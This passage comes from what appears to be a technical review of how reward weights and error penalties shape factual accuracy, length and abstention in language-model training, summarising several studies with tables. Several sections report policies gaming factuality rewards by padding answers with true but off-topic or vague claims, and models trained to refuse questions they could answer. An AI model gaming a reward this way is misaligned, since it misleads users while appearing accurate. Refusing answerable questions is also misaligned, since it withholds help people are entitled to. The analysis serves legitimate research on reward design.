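The fit can instead use answers that the developer has ranked herself. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) did this at OpenAI for refusals. A language model judged whether statements such as "contains an apology" or "is judgemental" were true of an answer. OpenAI then fitted weights for these statements so that the total reward put a set of synthetic answers in the intended order. The same method would work for factual errors, with the developer deciding which inaccurate answers should rank below which dull ones.

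A ranking of answers is still compatible with a wide range of values for λ. Suppose she wants a weighted sum to produce the order B, A, C, D. Giving 0.05 for a true claim and −0.24 for a false one does so, with a λ of 4.8 and a threshold of 83%. Giving 0.01 and −0.2 also does so, with a λ of 20 and a threshold of 95%. Any λ above 4.3 can produce this order if the reward for a true claim is set to suit it. Ranking more answers narrows the range, especially when she compares pairs in which one answer's advantages almost make up for its extra error.

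ENCORE itself doesn't fit weights at all. It looks at how widely each score is spread over its possible values, measured by its entropy H, and gives the less spread-out scores more weight:

weight ∝ exp(−H / 2)

Li and colleagues had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy matched human preferences less often (correlation −0.93). On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, their entropy-based weights gave 88.5% accuracy in identifying the preferred answer, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights learned by a small network.

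Entropy is a poor guide to how much weight factual errors should get. A checker that flags 1% of answers has an entropy of 0.06, and one that flags half of them has an entropy of 0.69, so the first gets about 1.4 times the weight regardless of which is right. A broken checker that passes everything has zero entropy and gets the most weight. Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about rules that don't score better answers higher. The theorem gives a reason to drop uninformative scores, but a score can vary a great deal and still be informative. They also measure success by agreement with human preferences, so even a perfect result would reproduce the weight people already give to errors.

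### Taking length out of the quality score

Since labellers often favour longer answers, a reward model's quality score partly measures length. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that learns to correlate with length and another that training discourages from doing so. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other.

Removing length from the quality score stops rewarding the policy for words as such, but it doesn't distinguish padding from substance. An answer with twelve relevant true claims has to be longer than one with three. If the quality score can't rise with length, it will tend to reward claims per word and miss some of the value of a fuller answer. A separate count of true claims, with diminishing returns, can restore that value. Removing length also doesn't determine how heavily errors are penalised. The quality score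 is still trained on overall preferences, so a short answer with a confident mistake can score as well as before.

Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN on a small model, using prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They measured true quality with a larger reward model. Quality fell during PPO training with ODIN, so they conclude that correcting for length alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. Quality rose steadily when they combined an ordinary preference model with a second model that scored several attributes, including correctness and verbosity.

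The combination was less successful at picking the best of many answers, where it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model had little training data and scored answers badly. Training one model to produce both kinds of output worked better in both tests. However, the larger reward model had itself learned from human preferences, so these results are better evidence about general quality than about factual accuracy.

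### Why the written weight isn't the effective one

A score's influence on the reward depends on both its weight and how much the score varies. Suppose a developer gives factual precision a weight of 0.5 and style a weight of 0.2. Among the answers the policy writes to a typical prompt, precision has a standard deviation of 0.05 and style has one of 0.25. Variation in precision then changes the reward by about 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, while variation in style changes it by about 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is twice as much even though style has less than half the weight.

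Dividing each score by its standard deviation fixes this mismatch but creates another. When errors are rare, accuracy scores vary little, and the division magnifies their small differences. It also gives every quality the same influence before weighting, whether or not the differences matter to a reader. Verma tried four versions of normalising the five parts of the search agent's reward separately, and none beat the ordinary gated reward. Verma attributes this to correctness no longer dominating the reward after normalisation. Two of the four versions crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence for any explanation.

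Correlation between scores can reverse the effect of a weight. Suppose accuracy and detail both have positive weights, and their weighted scores have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. If more detailed answers tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.6, the correlation between accuracy and the total reward is −0.12. The more accurate answers in the group then get slightly lower rewards on average, although accuracy has a positive weight. The policy could still gain by becoming more accurate at the same level of detail, but if it can't easily change one without the other, training will make its answers more detailed and less accurate. The accuracy weight has to rise by a fifth to bring the correlation to zero, and has to double to give accuracy as much influence as detail.

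Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, report a case in which extra weight seemed to backfire. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into flow diagrams. Programs scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on whether it followed the rules of the notation, how easy it was to read, and how well it matched a reference diagram. The reward weighted these scores either equally or 3:1:1, with a different one emphasised each time. These are the results for the models that had first learned from example diagrams:

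| Quality given triple weight | Llama: that quality's score, equal → triple weight | Qwen: that quality's score, equal → triple weight |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rules | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.888 → 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.923 → 0.946 |
| Matching the reference | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.548 |

Only one of the six emphasised scores rose, and in that run Qwen's score for following the rules fell from 0.888 to 0.812. When Rombach and colleagues put the extra weight on matching the reference, Qwen's readability rose to 0.962 instead. They suggest that readability is the easiest of the three to improve, because a model can always draw a simpler diagram. They also point out that the training method compares only four diagrams at a time. The comparison is mostly noise if all four are about equally good on the emphasised quality.

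Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, but their evidence is weaker than the table suggests. They ran each configuration once, and their significance tests account for variation between test descriptions but not between training runs. Two Llama runs with mathematically identical equal-weight rewards scored 0.926 and 0.869 for following the rules. When they started from a Llama model that hadn't seen example diagrams, an equal-weight run collapsed to 0.664, almost exactly the score they attribute to the 3:1:1 weighting. From that starting point, the run that emphasised matching the reference beat the equal-weight run on all three qualities. Some of the collapses may therefore reflect bad luck or a poor starting point more than the weights.

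The results for Qwen, which didn't collapse under any of the weightings, are better evidence that giving a quality more weight may not improve it. They don't show that factual accuracy and style deserve equal weight in a chat assistant. Rombach and colleagues were looking for diagrams that scored well on all three measures, none of which accounts for how much a mistake would harm the person using the diagram.

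## What different weights do to long answers

To see how weights change long answers, Wu and colleagues trained the same policy three times. They kept the weights on factuality and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3, and set the weight on relevance to 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2. The experiment dates from 2023, and the policy, T5-large, is very small by today's standards. The reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness also graded the results:

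| Relevance weight | Relevant sub-sentences | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Before reinforcement learning, 74.9% of sentences had no factual error. Training with a relevance weight of 0.4 raised that share by only one point, even though factuality had the largest of the three weights. Halving the relevance weight while keeping the factuality weight the same raised it by another ten points.

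Wu and colleagues explain that the relevance model penalises background information. A policy trained with a high relevance weight therefore answers directly and copies less from the passages supplied with each question. More than 80% of the factual errors labellers found were in direct answers, so copying background raises the share of correct sentences without correcting the answer itself.

If sentences are about equally long, multiplying the average answer length by the share of flawed sentences gives a rough estimate of the flawed text per answer. The estimates are 18.0, 18.2 and 15.3 for relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.3 added correct text but left the amount of flawed text almost unchanged. The amount of flawed text fell only when the weight was lowered to 0.2.

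Wu and colleagues also dropped one reward model at a time. These results come from a different set of questions, and the last column is the same rough calculation:

| Reward models used | Relevant sub-sentences | Sentences without a factual error | Average length | Flawed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 97 | 26 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 102 | 18 |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 179 | 41 |
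| No factuality model | 71.6% | 64.0% | 78 | 28 |
| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 94 | 19 |

Without the factuality model, the policy became less accurate than it had been before training. It learned to answer without using the passages, and it invented facts. A developer who leaves factuality out of the reward therefore can't assume that accuracy will stay the same.

Dropping the relevance model made the policy copy long stretches of the passages. Its accuracy also fell, even though lowering the relevance weight to 0.2 had raised it. Labellers didn't check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so the factuality model learned little about the kind of text this policy wrote, which may explain the drop.

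These results are a poor guide to a chat assistant that answers from memory. "Factual" here meant agreeing with the supplied passages, so a policy could make its answers both longer and more accurate by copying from them. An assistant without passages may have to include things it doesn't know to write a longer answer. The evaluation also used the same three reward models that had trained the policies. People checked only the setting with a relevance weight of 0.3, on 200 questions, and also found fewer factual errors than before training.

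In *FoRAG*, Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024) extend this approach to answers that draw on web search. They split each sentence into smaller claims and train the reward model on the combined scores, so a half-right sentence can score higher than a wrong one. But they also define factuality as consistency with the retrieved text.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Answers written from memory are the subject of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Working mainly at Meta, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason at length before giving its answer. VeriScore, the checker that compares claims with web search results, counted the supported claims F and all claims T. The reward was:

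reward = F / (T + 1) + w(detail) × log(1 + F) + w(rel) × B

B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained Llama, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The original VeriScore needed about two minutes per answer, so Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 example answers, then used another 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a variant of GRPO compared the rewards of four answers without dividing by their standard deviation, so the absolute size of each weight mattered. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

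| w(detail) | w(rel) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone halved unsupported claims and also increased the number of supported ones. The +1 in the precision reward, F / (T + 1), favours longer answers when precision is equal. This works against the shortening that Chen and colleagues had warned a precision reward causes. At 75% precision, going from 40 claims to 80 raises the reward by 0.009, slightly more than the detail term adds for the same change when its weight is 0.01.

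Even so, GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Chen and colleagues attribute this to facts in the trained model's answers that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, for example, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

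Suppose such an answer contains 31 claims, all true. It scores 31/32, or 0.97. A useful answer about Wildes with eight true claims and two false ones scores 8/11, or 0.73, and the relevance bonus of 0.1 raises that to only 0.83.

A bonus of 0.1 still raised the average win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, though it lowered precision by 1.6 points. It probably works because training compares answers to the same prompt, and their precision scores are usually much closer than in this example. When two answers differ in precision by less than 0.1, the bonus can decide between them. It can therefore stop a policy from drifting off topic, but may be too small to correct one that already writes essays on immigration law.

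The two settings without a relevance bonus also show that counting claims can be a misleading way to judge answers. With w(detail) at 0.01 and no bonus, the policy made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than Chen and colleagues' main model, which used only the bonus. It would therefore score higher under any error penalty λ. But its win rate was 36.9%, against 54.4% for the main model, and Chen and colleagues found that it added general statements that were true but less relevant.

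Raising the detail weight from 0.01 to 0.1 brought this problem back even with the relevance bonus in place. The average answer gained about four unsupported claims, and the win rate fell from 51.8% to 45.7%. Precision barely moved, from 67.1% to 67.0%, so a developer who tracked only precision would miss both changes.

The detail term also lets the model raise its expected reward by adding claims it is less sure of. When 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding another claim under F / (T + 1) alone raises the expected reward only if that claim is more than 73% likely to be supported. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers this threshold to 65%, which is equivalent to cutting λ from 2.7 to 1.8. A weight of 0.01 lowers it only to 72%.

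That makes the effect of the smaller weight hard to explain. When w(detail) is 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds only about 0.007 to the reward, yet adding this term to the precision reward changed precision by 4.8 points and the win rate by 6.6. Chen and colleagues give one result per setting, so part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The effect of the relevance bonus is more convincing because it raised the win rate both without the detail term (by 10.9 points) and with it (by 14.9 points).

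### Where the average comes from

The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks. LongFact asks for several paragraphs about an object or concept, FAVA contains information-seeking questions, and AlpacaFact contains fact-seeking requests from real users. Biography asks for the lives of people with Wikipedia articles. Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard contain prompts on which models often make things up. For the main model, the results were:

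| Benchmark | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

Precision rose by about 20 points or more on every benchmark. The win rate was clearly above 50% only on LongFact and Biography, and it was lowest on Factory-Hard, where precision rose the most. Most of these results are better described as no loss of helpfulness than as a gain.

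Chen and colleagues also trained a version with DPO. They chose pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within about 10% of each other in length, without considering relevance. This version reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. Matching the lengths kept the answers from shrinking much but did nothing to keep them on topic.

A high win rate is also weak evidence that readers are better off, because GPT-4o seems to penalise errors only slightly. It preferred the answers of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, to those of Qwen 2.5 32B in 68% of comparisons, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. No people checked the answers, because checking one long answer by hand costs about $4. The final evaluation used different language models from those that supplied the reward, but the evaluation and the reward both relied on VeriScore's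 method.

### An independent attempt at reproduction

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. FLAME trains on pairs of answers ranked by precision. FactAlign labels an answer as good if its combined score for precision and detail is above the model's average. KnowRL and FAITH reward correct short answers, although FAITH's developers present it as a general method.

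Amatya and colleagues trained all five on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on 490 biographies and 248 general factual requests:

| Method | Biographies: supported / all claims | Biographies: precision | General: supported / all claims | General: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 / 27.6 | 35.1% | 19.9 / 29.4 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 10.6 / 23.5 | 33.8% | 18.2 / 26.6 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 / 27.1 | 34.3% | 18.1 / 28.1 | 59.8% |
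| KnowRL | 11.3 / 29.8 | 28.1% | 20.8 / 33.1 | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 / 25.4 | 34.2% | 17.6 / 25.4 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.1 / 0.1 | 10.1% |

None of the methods clearly beat the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies only because its biographies were so short. Fine-tuning on short answers cut their average length from 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning did not increase it. FactGRPO made one small but statistically significant gain on biographies, in a score that combines precision with detail and ignores irrelevant claims. The gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed the number of claims that counts as full detail.

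They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, an early version generated a disclaimer that it had no information on him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it generated facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. Amatya and colleagues had left the relevance bonus out of this version by mistake. They argue that the bonus is too small to matter, since it can add at most 0.1.

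They call this reward hacking, but the evidence that training caused it is weak. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies from every method that wrote long answers, and FactGRPO's share was the lowest. The untrained model also wrote them. When a language model removed irrelevant claims from the biographies, the untrained model lost 1.4 of its 12.0 supported claims and FactGRPO lost 1.1 of 10.1. On the general requests, however, FactGRPO lost 25% of its supported claims and the untrained model lost 20%. These shares are probably too high, because two annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals in a sample of claims.

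A better-supported criticism is that the reward does not discourage such claims. Amatya and colleagues found that answers with more of them earned higher rewards. If a policy already pads its answers, a reward like this favours continued padding.

The reproduction doesn't overturn Meta's results either, because its training barely raised the reward and so can't show what happens when the reward rises a lot. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, 11% of the published training. They also trained only a small adapter (extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed), whereas Meta updated the whole model. In the first of two runs, the average reward rose from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80. The second run, which included the relevance bonus, behaved similarly.

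Each method was also trained only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random seed. The supervised stage alone accounts for most of FactGRPO's effect. Its precision on biographies was 35.3% before reinforcement learning and 34.2% afterwards.

Amatya and colleagues' tests in the original set-ups are more informative about two of the other methods. The researchers retrained FLAME at its full size of 70 billion parameters and confirmed that it improves factual precision. But its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with those of a similar model trained without the factuality steps, while FLAME's developers had reported 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues had to replace the unpublished reward models and use a newer judge, and these changes may explain some of the gap.

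FactAlign's published model did better. On 190 prompts, it averaged 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for the model it started from. This independent check shows that training can reduce errors without making answers less detailed. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign on a smaller model without the general chat data its developers had added, its score fell. The general data may therefore matter as much as the factuality signal.

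### When answers get shorter

FLAME ranks answers by precision alone, while FactAlign's score also rewards detail by counting supported claims. In the common test, FLAME's biographies had 15% fewer claims than the untrained model's, and FactAlign's had 2% fewer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, provide a more direct test, because they varied the weight on truthfulness. Their "dual-fact" method, developed at Baidu, prepares its evidence before reinforcement learning begins. The starting model answers each question eight times, and a checker compares the claims with Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist of facts that the model knows. Supported and refuted claims together train a small model to score truthfulness. During reinforcement learning, an answer can then earn three rewards:

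- recall, the share of the checklist that the answer covers
- checklist precision, the share of the checklist facts it addresses that it gets right
- truthfulness, the average score of all its claims

The three weights add up to 1. The full reward also includes a general preference score with a weight of 0.1, a length penalty and a check on format. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B on three benchmarks, with win rates against the starting model:

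| Recall | Checklist precision | Truthfulness | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 43.5% | 66.1% | – | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 49.0% | 69.5% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 51.2% | 69.2% | 95.4% | 70.3% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
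| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 67.9% | 43.4% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

In Li and colleagues' results, precision on LongWiki rose by 13 points as the truthfulness weight rose from 0 to 1/2, while recall stayed between 68% and 70%. Recall collapsed only in the two settings that gave it no weight. Those two settings also put more weight on truthfulness, so the table can't fully separate the two changes, but the missing reward for recall is the more likely cause. Li and colleagues describe a steady trade-off, in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall, but their results look more like a sudden drop in recall. A developer who wants fewer errors can probably raise the weight on truthfulness a long way, as long as the reward still favours including the facts a reader needs.

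Even at moderate settings, the win rate on Factory, whose prompts are harder, fell from 81.5% to 65.5% as the truthfulness weight rose to 1/2. The very high win rates on LongFact may partly reflect length, because the trained models made many more claims and language models that act as judges often favour longer answers.

Comparisons with simpler rewards support the same explanation. Li and colleagues used GRPO with a reward for factual precision to train another 14B model that had already learned to reason. Its precision on LongWiki rose from 53.2% to 64.7%, but its recall fell from 50.3% to 47.2%, and it won only 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact. When they added a reward for the number of claims, precision was 56.8%, recall rose to 61.6% and the win rate was 70.3%.

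The checklist discourages off-topic facts better than counting claims does, because it consists of facts the model gave in answer to the question. General facts about immigration law would earn recall for a question about Leon Wildes only if they were on his list, though they could still raise the truthfulness average. The method also can't reward a fact that the starting model never mentioned in its eight attempts, and it relies on Wikipedia to decide what is true.

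### Pass/fail rewards and length

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward, the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). An answer gets 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. This reward has no term for detail or relevance, so the KL penalty has to preserve the starting model's other qualities.

Fully supported answers all get the same reward, so under the formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A long correct answer therefore stays as likely relative to a short correct one as it was before training. But short answers are correct more often, so the average answer still gets shorter.

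Suppose a policy writes short and long answers equally often, and 80% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones contain no errors. With β = 0.3, the reward multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by 28 before rescaling. Short answers then make up 78% of the policy's answers, and weakening the KL penalty further can't raise that share above 80%. If the reward were higher for short answers simply because they were short, their share could approach 100%.

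*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for this reward, using it as a baseline against a continuous reward based on VeriScore, following Chen and colleagues. The scores below combine precision with detail and are averaged over five benchmarks. Once an answer reaches the expected number of supported claims, further detail doesn't raise its score.

| Model | Untrained | Continuous reward | Pass/fail reward | Calibration-aware generation |
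|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, although their formulas treat a single error very differently. The choice of model mattered much more. Both rewards raised Llama's score by more than six points but did not improve the scores of the two smaller Qwen models. Both groups used the same Llama model, so its gain also suggests that the reproduction's flat result is partly due to short training. The comparison isn't exact, because Luo and colleagues first taught Llama to reason and used GPT-5 in their version of the checker.

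These scores can't show whether the two rewards have the same side effects, because a short, precise answer and a long, less precise one can get the same combined score. Luo and colleagues also had less reason to tune these rewards, since they ran them as baselines for their own method.

### Filtering the answer instead of penalising it

Luo and colleagues' own method, calibration-aware generation, doesn't use a factuality reward. The model first reasons about a question and answers it as usual. VeriScore then checks each step of the reasoning, and a step is labelled "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims have support. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to keep the reliable content and drop or soften the rest. The model then trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer to learn to judge its own steps and leave out the doubtful ones. The two smaller Qwen models also learned from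 the 14B model in a further stage, which is included in their scores in the table.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing that wasn't in the original answer or reasoning, so the gain came from leaving things out.

The trained models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning was only 3% to 13% shorter. The combined score rose anyway, partly because it limits the credit for detail. If the expected number of supported claims is 20, an answer that goes from 50 supported claims to 20 loses no credit, even if a reader wanted the other 30. A developer should therefore look at the number of supported claims as well as the score.

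The method has no explicit error penalty, but it still sets how much errors matter through the share of a step's claims that must be supported for the step to count as "reliable". This share works like the confidence threshold. If a step is kept only when at least 75% of its claims are supported, the implied λ is 3. Luo and colleagues tried several shares and kept the one that performed best on a test, so their choice doesn't reflect how much harm an error does.

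They also showed that the labels control the length of the answers. When they switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable" at random, the answers grew longer, and the reverse switch made them shorter. Users of this method can therefore adjust how cautious the answers are after training by changing the labels, which isn't possible with a policy trained on a fixed penalty.

### Vague and repeated claims

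Answers get shorter under some reward formulas, but rewarding detail can prevent this. Off-topic facts are harder to avoid, because they appear even before training and any reward that counts supported claims encourages them. Vagueness is probably just as hard to avoid, but none of these studies measured it separately.

In a FactAlign biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore accepted the claims that she was a community leader and that she was an activist. It counted the first claim twice because the wording differed by one letter. It rejected the more specific claim that she was active in the civil rights movement in Mississippi. The policy would have scored higher if it had left out the place and the movement, and it was not penalised for the repetition.

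Neither the +1 in Meta's formula nor a pass/fail rule discourages vagueness, since both count a vague true claim as fully correct. The relevance bonus may not help either, because a vague statement about the right person is still on topic. The dual-fact checklist removes duplicates and unimportant facts, so repetition earns no extra recall. But if the starting model gave only vague answers, the checklist contains only vague facts, and the policy can cover all of them without stating anything specific.

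## What different penalties do to short answers and to saying "I don't know"

Vagueness and padding are much less of a problem with short factual questions. Each answer is right, wrong or missing, so the percentage in each category shows most of a penalty's effect. The models in these studies have only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Several of the studies give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and vary the reward for abstaining, a. Answering then pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + a) / 2, which corresponds to

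λ = (1 + a) / (1 − a)

An abstention reward of −0.5 therefore corresponds to λ = 1/3, a reward of 0 to λ = 1, and a reward of 0.5 to λ = 3.

### From no penalty to λ = 3

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to work from. They tried four rewards:

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
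|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising λ from 1/3 to 1 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it from 1 to 3 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points, but it also cut right answers by 6.1 points.

Wei and colleagues' conclusion that λ = 1 works best depends on their score, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and so already sets λ = 1. If the score uses λ = 3 instead, the model trained with λ = 1 gets 56.6 − 3 × 19.4 = −1.6, and the one trained with λ = 3 gets +3.1. The model trained with λ = 3 is the better choice for anyone who would set λ above about 1.7 in the score.

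Most of the abstentions at λ = 1 seem well placed. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with λ = 1 abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with λ = 0 got nearly all of them wrong. On GSM8K, grade-school maths problems that it hadn't trained on, the λ = 1 model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

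Wei and colleagues also sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question as one the model couldn't answer if none was right. For those questions, they rewarded abstaining as highly as a right answer. This lowered the average score across four benchmarks from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

### The point where answering everything stops paying

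The same penalty can have very different effects on two models. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options. Each cell gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained:

| λ in training | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
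|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| 0.33 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 1.86 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite went from almost no abstention to total abstention, while Qwen changed gradually. Their starting accuracy probably explains much of the difference. If a policy answers everything and is right a share A of the time, it beats silence on average only when

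A > λ / (1 + λ), which is the same as λ < A / (1 − A)

This is the threshold rule applied to the average question instead of to each one. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered, so its break-even λ was 0.92, and its abstention rate jumped between λ = 0.6 and λ = 1. Qwen was right on 71%, so its break-even λ was 2.4, above every penalty in the sweep.

At λ = 1.86, Granite could do better than abstain on every question. The version trained with λ = 1 still answered 21 questions in 100, getting 15 right and 6 wrong. At λ = 1.86, those answers would score 15 − 1.86 × 6 = 3.8 points, whereas abstaining entirely would score zero.

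Jha and colleagues report that Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The 32.5% is for the untrained model without an "I don't know" option. With that option, the untrained model gave 27.3% wrong answers. Compared with the untrained model that had the option, training removed 17 points of wrong answers and 17 points of right ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 1. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

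### When accuracy rises in time

A break-even point calculated before training can be too low, because the model may become more accurate as it trains. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this with Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K. The model started out right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so the predicted switch to silence was at

λ = 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34

In one run with λ at about 2.9, 1.25 times the predicted value, the model kept answering. In two runs with λ at about 9.4, four times the predicted value, it ended up answering at most 3% of held-out problems. It could solve about 70% before training, so it was now refusing many problems within its ability.

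Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between rising accuracy and falling answer rate. At first, in groups of samples that contain both answers and abstentions, the abstentions earn more on average, so the model answers less often. Right answers still earn more than wrong ones, so its accuracy rises. If accuracy passes the threshold while answers are still common, the model starts answering more often again. With λ = 2.9, the threshold is about 75%, and accuracy had to rise by less than five points. With λ = 9.4, the threshold is 90%, and accuracy had to rise by twenty points.

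The best evidence for the race comes from a different task, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The model gets a small, certain reward for claiming without proof that the statement follows, and a larger reward for a checked demonstration that it doesn't. The unproved claim is therefore the safe option, like "I don't know" on GSM8K. Bottman and Oblomkov compared this scheme with a lottery that rewarded demonstrations at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine pairs of runs where demonstrations initially earned less on average than the unproved claim, five models kept giving demonstrations under the checked scheme, and none did under the lottery. This suggests that the five continued because they got better at demonstrations. The explanation is less certain for GSM8K, because there was no lottery run for abstention and only one run at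 λ = 2.9.

The race may also explain results from Reinforced Hesitation, a 2025 method by Mohamadi, Wang and Li that trains a separate model for each λ. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, one penalty made the model temporarily abstain too much, and a harsher one made it abstain on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary phase as the model learning where to abstain.

### How a policy drifts towards refusing everything

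Granite gave up answers that would have earned points. Che and colleagues explain how this can happen even when training includes a KL penalty.

In one of their simulations, the policy has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and 20% on the other half, and λ is 4.5, which sets the threshold for answering at 82%. On average, answering an easy question earns 0.45 and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy answers only the easy half and earns 0.225 per question overall.

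Let s be the probability that the policy answers, and let v be the internal score that sets it through the function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula, so s = σ(v). If m is the average reward for answering a question, raising v changes the expected reward at the rate

s(1 − s) × m

The KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with strength

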